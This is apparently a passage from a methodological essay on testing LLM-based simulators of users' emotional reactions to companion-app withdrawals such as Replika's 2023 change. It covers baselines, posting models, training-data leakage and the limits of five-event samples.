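The researcher should also compare the simulator's scores with those of baseline forecasts. The simplest baseline is a forecast of no change, which would have been a good forecast of well-being in the Character.AI panel. Another is the average effect of earlier withdrawals. A third could come from long-term users or forum moderators, who would make forecasts before the event. The researcher should keep these private until the simulator has finished, because a language model may simply copy human forecasts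 it has read, which Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* makes a comparison with human forecasters circular. Comparisons with human forecasters are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants, only one of which also had people predict the results of new scenarios.

The researcher should also ask the same model directly, without simulated users, what the average effect will be. *Bias Cascade* found that accurate judgments about social situations did not reliably lead to faithful simulations. If the direct answer is as accurate as the forecast from thousands of simulated users, the simulation has not improved the forecast.

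### A forecast of February 2023

Suppose a simulator forecasts that Replika's removal of erotic roleplay will raise the share of negative posts on its forums by 0.20 compared with the same weeks a year earlier, with a 90% interval of 0.14 to 0.26. De Freitas and colleagues observed a rise of 0.12. All the forecasts in this table are invented, except the baseline of no change.

| Forecast | Rise in negative share | Error |
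|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| No change | 0 | −0.12 |
| Average of earlier events | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Human forecasters | 0.15 | +0.03 |

The simulator got the direction right and beat the forecast of no change. But it overestimated the rise by two-thirds, and both other baselines did better. Its interval also missed the outcome, for a score of 0.12 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.52. If the human forecasters had given an interval from 0.05 to 0.25, they would have scored 0.20.

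The observed figure of 0.12 is uncertain too. De Freitas and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.71 for it, based on 26 daily differences. Dividing 0.12 by 5.71 gives a standard error of 0.021 and a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.16. The simulator's 0.20 lies outside this range, but we couldn't use these data to choose between forecasts of 0.09 and 0.15.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats each day as independent. A thread that makes people angry on Tuesday will often still be going on Wednesday. If the 26 days contained only as much information as nine independent days, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.20, and the simulator's forecast would be at the edge of it.

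The test result also depends on the choice of classifier. The same team's later study reported an unadjusted rise of 25 points. Compared with that figure, the simulator's forecast would be too low rather than too high, and its interval would contain the outcome. A researcher who had not named the classifier in advance could choose whichever result looked better.

The forum data allow only a rough check of the time course, and none of the spread between people.

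### From feelings to posts

A more basic problem with the example is that a simulator of feelings forecasts how upset each user will be, while De Freitas and colleagues measured the share of posts that a classifier labelled negative. To forecast that share, the simulator also needs a measurement layer that models who posts, how often and about what, and then runs the same classifier on the simulated posts.

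For the forum as a whole,

negative share = (sum over users of posts written × share of them negative) / (total posts written).

Counting posts gives someone who writes thirty of them thirty times the weight of someone who writes one, and it leaves out anyone who grieves without posting.

Suppose 1,000 people each wrote one post in January, and 25% of the posts were negative. In February there are 4,000 posts and 38% are negative, roughly as on the Replika forums. Very different reactions could have produced those figures:

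| | A few very upset users | Everyone somewhat upset |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected | 100 | 1,000 |
| Posts by each affected user | 31 | 4 |
| Share of their posts that is negative | 42% | 38% |
| Posts by everyone else | 900, of which 25% negative | None |
| Total posts | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Negative share overall | 38% | 38% |

Without a model of users' posting behavior, a forecast of how many users are distressed doesn't imply any particular share of negative posts. A simulator that forecast distress among 10% of users could therefore match the observed share, and so could one that forecast it among all users.

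Adding one creates another difficulty, because errors in the simulated feelings and posting habits can offset each other and still give the right share of negative posts. The researcher can reduce this risk by also scoring the number of posts and the number of people posting. A simulator would have been right for the wrong reasons if it matched the negative share on the Replika forums but forecast no increase in posting.

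Some of the tools for this already exist. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* simulates users who each see a feed of 40 posts at each of 20 steps, and measures their engagement with news posts. A simulated companion forum would also need users who read one another's complaints and decide whether to join in, moderators who remove some posts, and people who have never visited the forum.

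A survey needs a much simpler measurement layer, because a simulated user can answer the same questionnaire as a real one. The simulator still has to account for people who don't answer, but it doesn't have to estimate how many posts a grieving person writes.

### What the model has already read

If a model was trained after February 2023, its training data may include the news reports about Replika, the paper by De Freitas and colleagues, and many of the forum posts used to score its forecasts. If it forecasts grief, it may only be repeating that data. This exposure to the outcome through training data is called leakage. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises the same concern about testing social simulations on past events.

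Faint traces are enough to distort a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaked forecast P as a mixture of the honest forecast H and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

P = (1 − w)H + wY.

Here w is the share of the leaked information that the model uses. A forecast's squared error is (P − Y)², where P is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The leak removes a fraction w(2 − w) of this error. Suppose a model without the leak gives a 30% chance that negative posts will outnumber positive ones after Replika's update. Negative posts did outnumber positive ones, so its error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the model uses half of the leaked information (w = 0.5), the forecast rises to 65% and the error falls by three-quarters, to about 0.12.

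The formula also implies that leakage helps most when an outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. Replika's removal of erotic roleplay probably meets both conditions. The training data of English-language models probably contains much less about users' reactions to Xiaoice's filter, but hardly anyone measured those reactions.

A common check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models on questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, enough to fail the check. Questions settled soon after the cutoff are easier because less has changed since the training data was collected.

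The way a researcher chooses and words the questions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues describe a dataset of forecasting questions written from news reports. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked in advance. A question about how users reacted to an app update on 3 February 2023 likewise implies that they reacted. The researcher can make this less obvious by also asking about updates that drew little reaction, chosen at random from a full list of the app's changes.

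### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. The instruction removed only 48% of the accuracy gap between questions whose answers the models had probably seen and those whose answers they couldn't have seen. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Checking a simulated user's thoughts for mentions of the real Replika would therefore be a poor way to detect leakage.

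Some of that gap could come from the effect Zhang and Stadie describe, in which models have more information about recent times. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. But DeepSeek also had more recent background information, so the comparison doesn't completely separate memory from knowledge of the period.

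An older model gives much better protection. Paleka and colleagues recommend relying on the release date rather than the stated training cutoff, which can be wrong by months. A model released in 2022, with no later updates and no web search, cannot have had access to text about February 2023. But it will be a much weaker simulator than anything a researcher would use now, so its failure wouldn't show that a current model would fail.

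Researchers have also trained models only on text written before a fixed date. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used a family of these models with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The models have about 1.55 billion parameters, which is probably too few for a convincing simulated user, but they are useful for measuring what a larger model remembers. The researchers gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had exceeded 2%. They scored the answers by how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Some models that couldn't have known most of the answers still scored about 0.64, apparently because they associated certain periods with growth.

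A researcher could run a similar probe for Replika by giving a current model only the app's name and a month, and asking whether the app's users became more negative. The researcher should compare its answers with those of a model trained only on data from before that month, because even that model might predict a bad year for a controversial app.

Another remedy is to disguise the event by calling Replika "Companion A", moving the event to another country and changing the dates. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes exchanging names between similar texts so that the details remain plausible. But disguises can remove information the forecast needs. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from transcripts of calls with investors. The calls took place after the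 model's training cutoff, so it couldn't have memorized the outcomes, yet it predicted less well when names and numbers were masked. For example, 10,000 layoffs can mean collapse at a struggling retailer but sensible cost-cutting at a profitable technology company, and masking the details hides that difference.

Disguising an event can also raise accuracy. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), removing company names from headlines improved GPT-3.5's results on past data, apparently because the names had interfered with its analysis. So a change in accuracy after disguising an event doesn't show how much the model remembered.

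Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that models can often identify masked text. Replika would be especially hard to mask, because a companion app that stops sexual roleplay just as an Italian regulator takes action is recognisable under any name. Removing the sexual roleplay from the description would lose part of what upset people.

The best remedy is to test on events after the model's release, though this means waiting. The Chinese shutdowns of July 2026 would work for a model released before April, when the government issued the rules, but researchers measured the shutdowns' effects poorly. ByteDance was due to close Doubao's archive of old conversations on 15 October 2026, so a forecast registered in early October could not have drawn on the outcome. The researcher would also have to turn off web search or limit it to a fixed collection of documents. When Paleka and colleagues searched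 for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, presumably because of what happened later.

A test can be free of leakage and still be poor. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cautions that strict control of dates doesn't guarantee that a test resembles real use. Even a flawless forecast of next month's forum posts would show only that the simulator can predict forum posts. A current model may also have learned from reports about Replika that people grieve for lost companions. It can legitimately use that knowledge to forecast reactions to a later closure, as a human forecaster could, but it can do so without simulating anyone.

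### Five events are very few

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and the four later withdrawals make five events. If a simulator guessed at random whether people would be more or less upset after each, it would get all five right with probability

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

or about 3%. This would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but guessing is the wrong comparison. "People are upset when they lose something they value" also gets all five right, and it needs no simulator. If that rule is right 95% of the time and the simulator 98% of the time, five correct answers are only (0.98/0.95)⁵ ≈ 1.17 times as likely from the simulator. They would hardly help anyone decide between the two.

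Ranking the events by severity would be a harder test, because five events have 120 possible orders and the simple rule doesn't predict any particular one. But a ranking needs the same outcome measured in the same way for each event, and no such measurements exist for these five. The researcher could also include updates that most users accepted, where the rule might give the wrong answer.

More users can't fully make up for having few events. Suppose the simulator's average error varies between events with a standard deviation of τ, individual errors within an event have a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher surveys n people in each of K events. The standard error of the simulator's overall average error is

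√((τ² + σ²/n) / K).

With τ = 0.1, σ = 0.6 and 500 people surveyed in each of five events, this is 0.046 points. Surveying 5,000 people per event reduces it only to 0.045, whereas surveying 500 people in each of 19 events, the number Do and colleagues studied, reduces it to 0.024. A large survey of one event is still useful for testing whether the simulator predicts who will be hurt most, because each person provides a separate comparison in that test.

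Small samples also make leakage hard to detect from accuracy alone. Arunkumar and colleagues had 150 monthly forecasts covering 50 quarters of economic growth, and could reliably detect only differences in error of about 9% to 13%, while the apparent advantage from memory was a few per cent. With five withdrawals, a researcher would have little hope of measuring leakage afterwards, and so would have to prevent it.

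### What a pass or a failure would license

If a simulator beats every baseline on several new closures and correctly identifies which users take them worst, a company planning another closure could reasonably use it to estimate how many people will need support. The company could also use it to choose between one week's notice and four, if the tests included both. These results wouldn't justify using the simulator to forecast users' lives after five years with a companion, because every tested forecast was about losing one.

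A failure needs diagnosis. If the simulator forecasts survey answers well but forum posts badly, the posting model is probably at fault. If it fails only when the researcher disguises the event, its earlier success may have come from memorized data about the event, or the disguise may have removed important information. If a current model with full information predicts the results of a good survey less accurately than a forecast of "no change", nobody should use it to plan a withdrawal. That would also be a reason to doubt its five-year forecasts, though not a conclusive one, because reactions to a sudden loss may be harder to forecast than slow changes in people's lives.

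Companies hold most of the data that a good test needs. They would have to release, or let independent researchers use:

- a dated list of every change to the companion, including those nobody complained about, and which users received each one
- sign-up dates and records of use for a random sample of accounts, including closed ones
- regular survey answers from the same people on loneliness, time with others and whether they are glad they started, continuing after they leave
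- results from randomised tests of new features, with well-being measured alongside use

Private conversations could stay with the company. Researchers could send it a finished simulator to run on its own computers, and receive only the scores.

The randomised tests would do the most to relieve the shortage of events, but a company could release only those that made it look good. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton that would make this harder. The researcher defines the full set of scenarios in advance, draws a random sample, and holds back part of it for scoring. The measured accuracy is then valid for the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of it. A company that ran 200 feature tests a year could publish the list and let outsiders draw 40. This would measure how well the simulator forecasts the effects of that company's feature changes, which are smaller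 than a closure but much more frequent.
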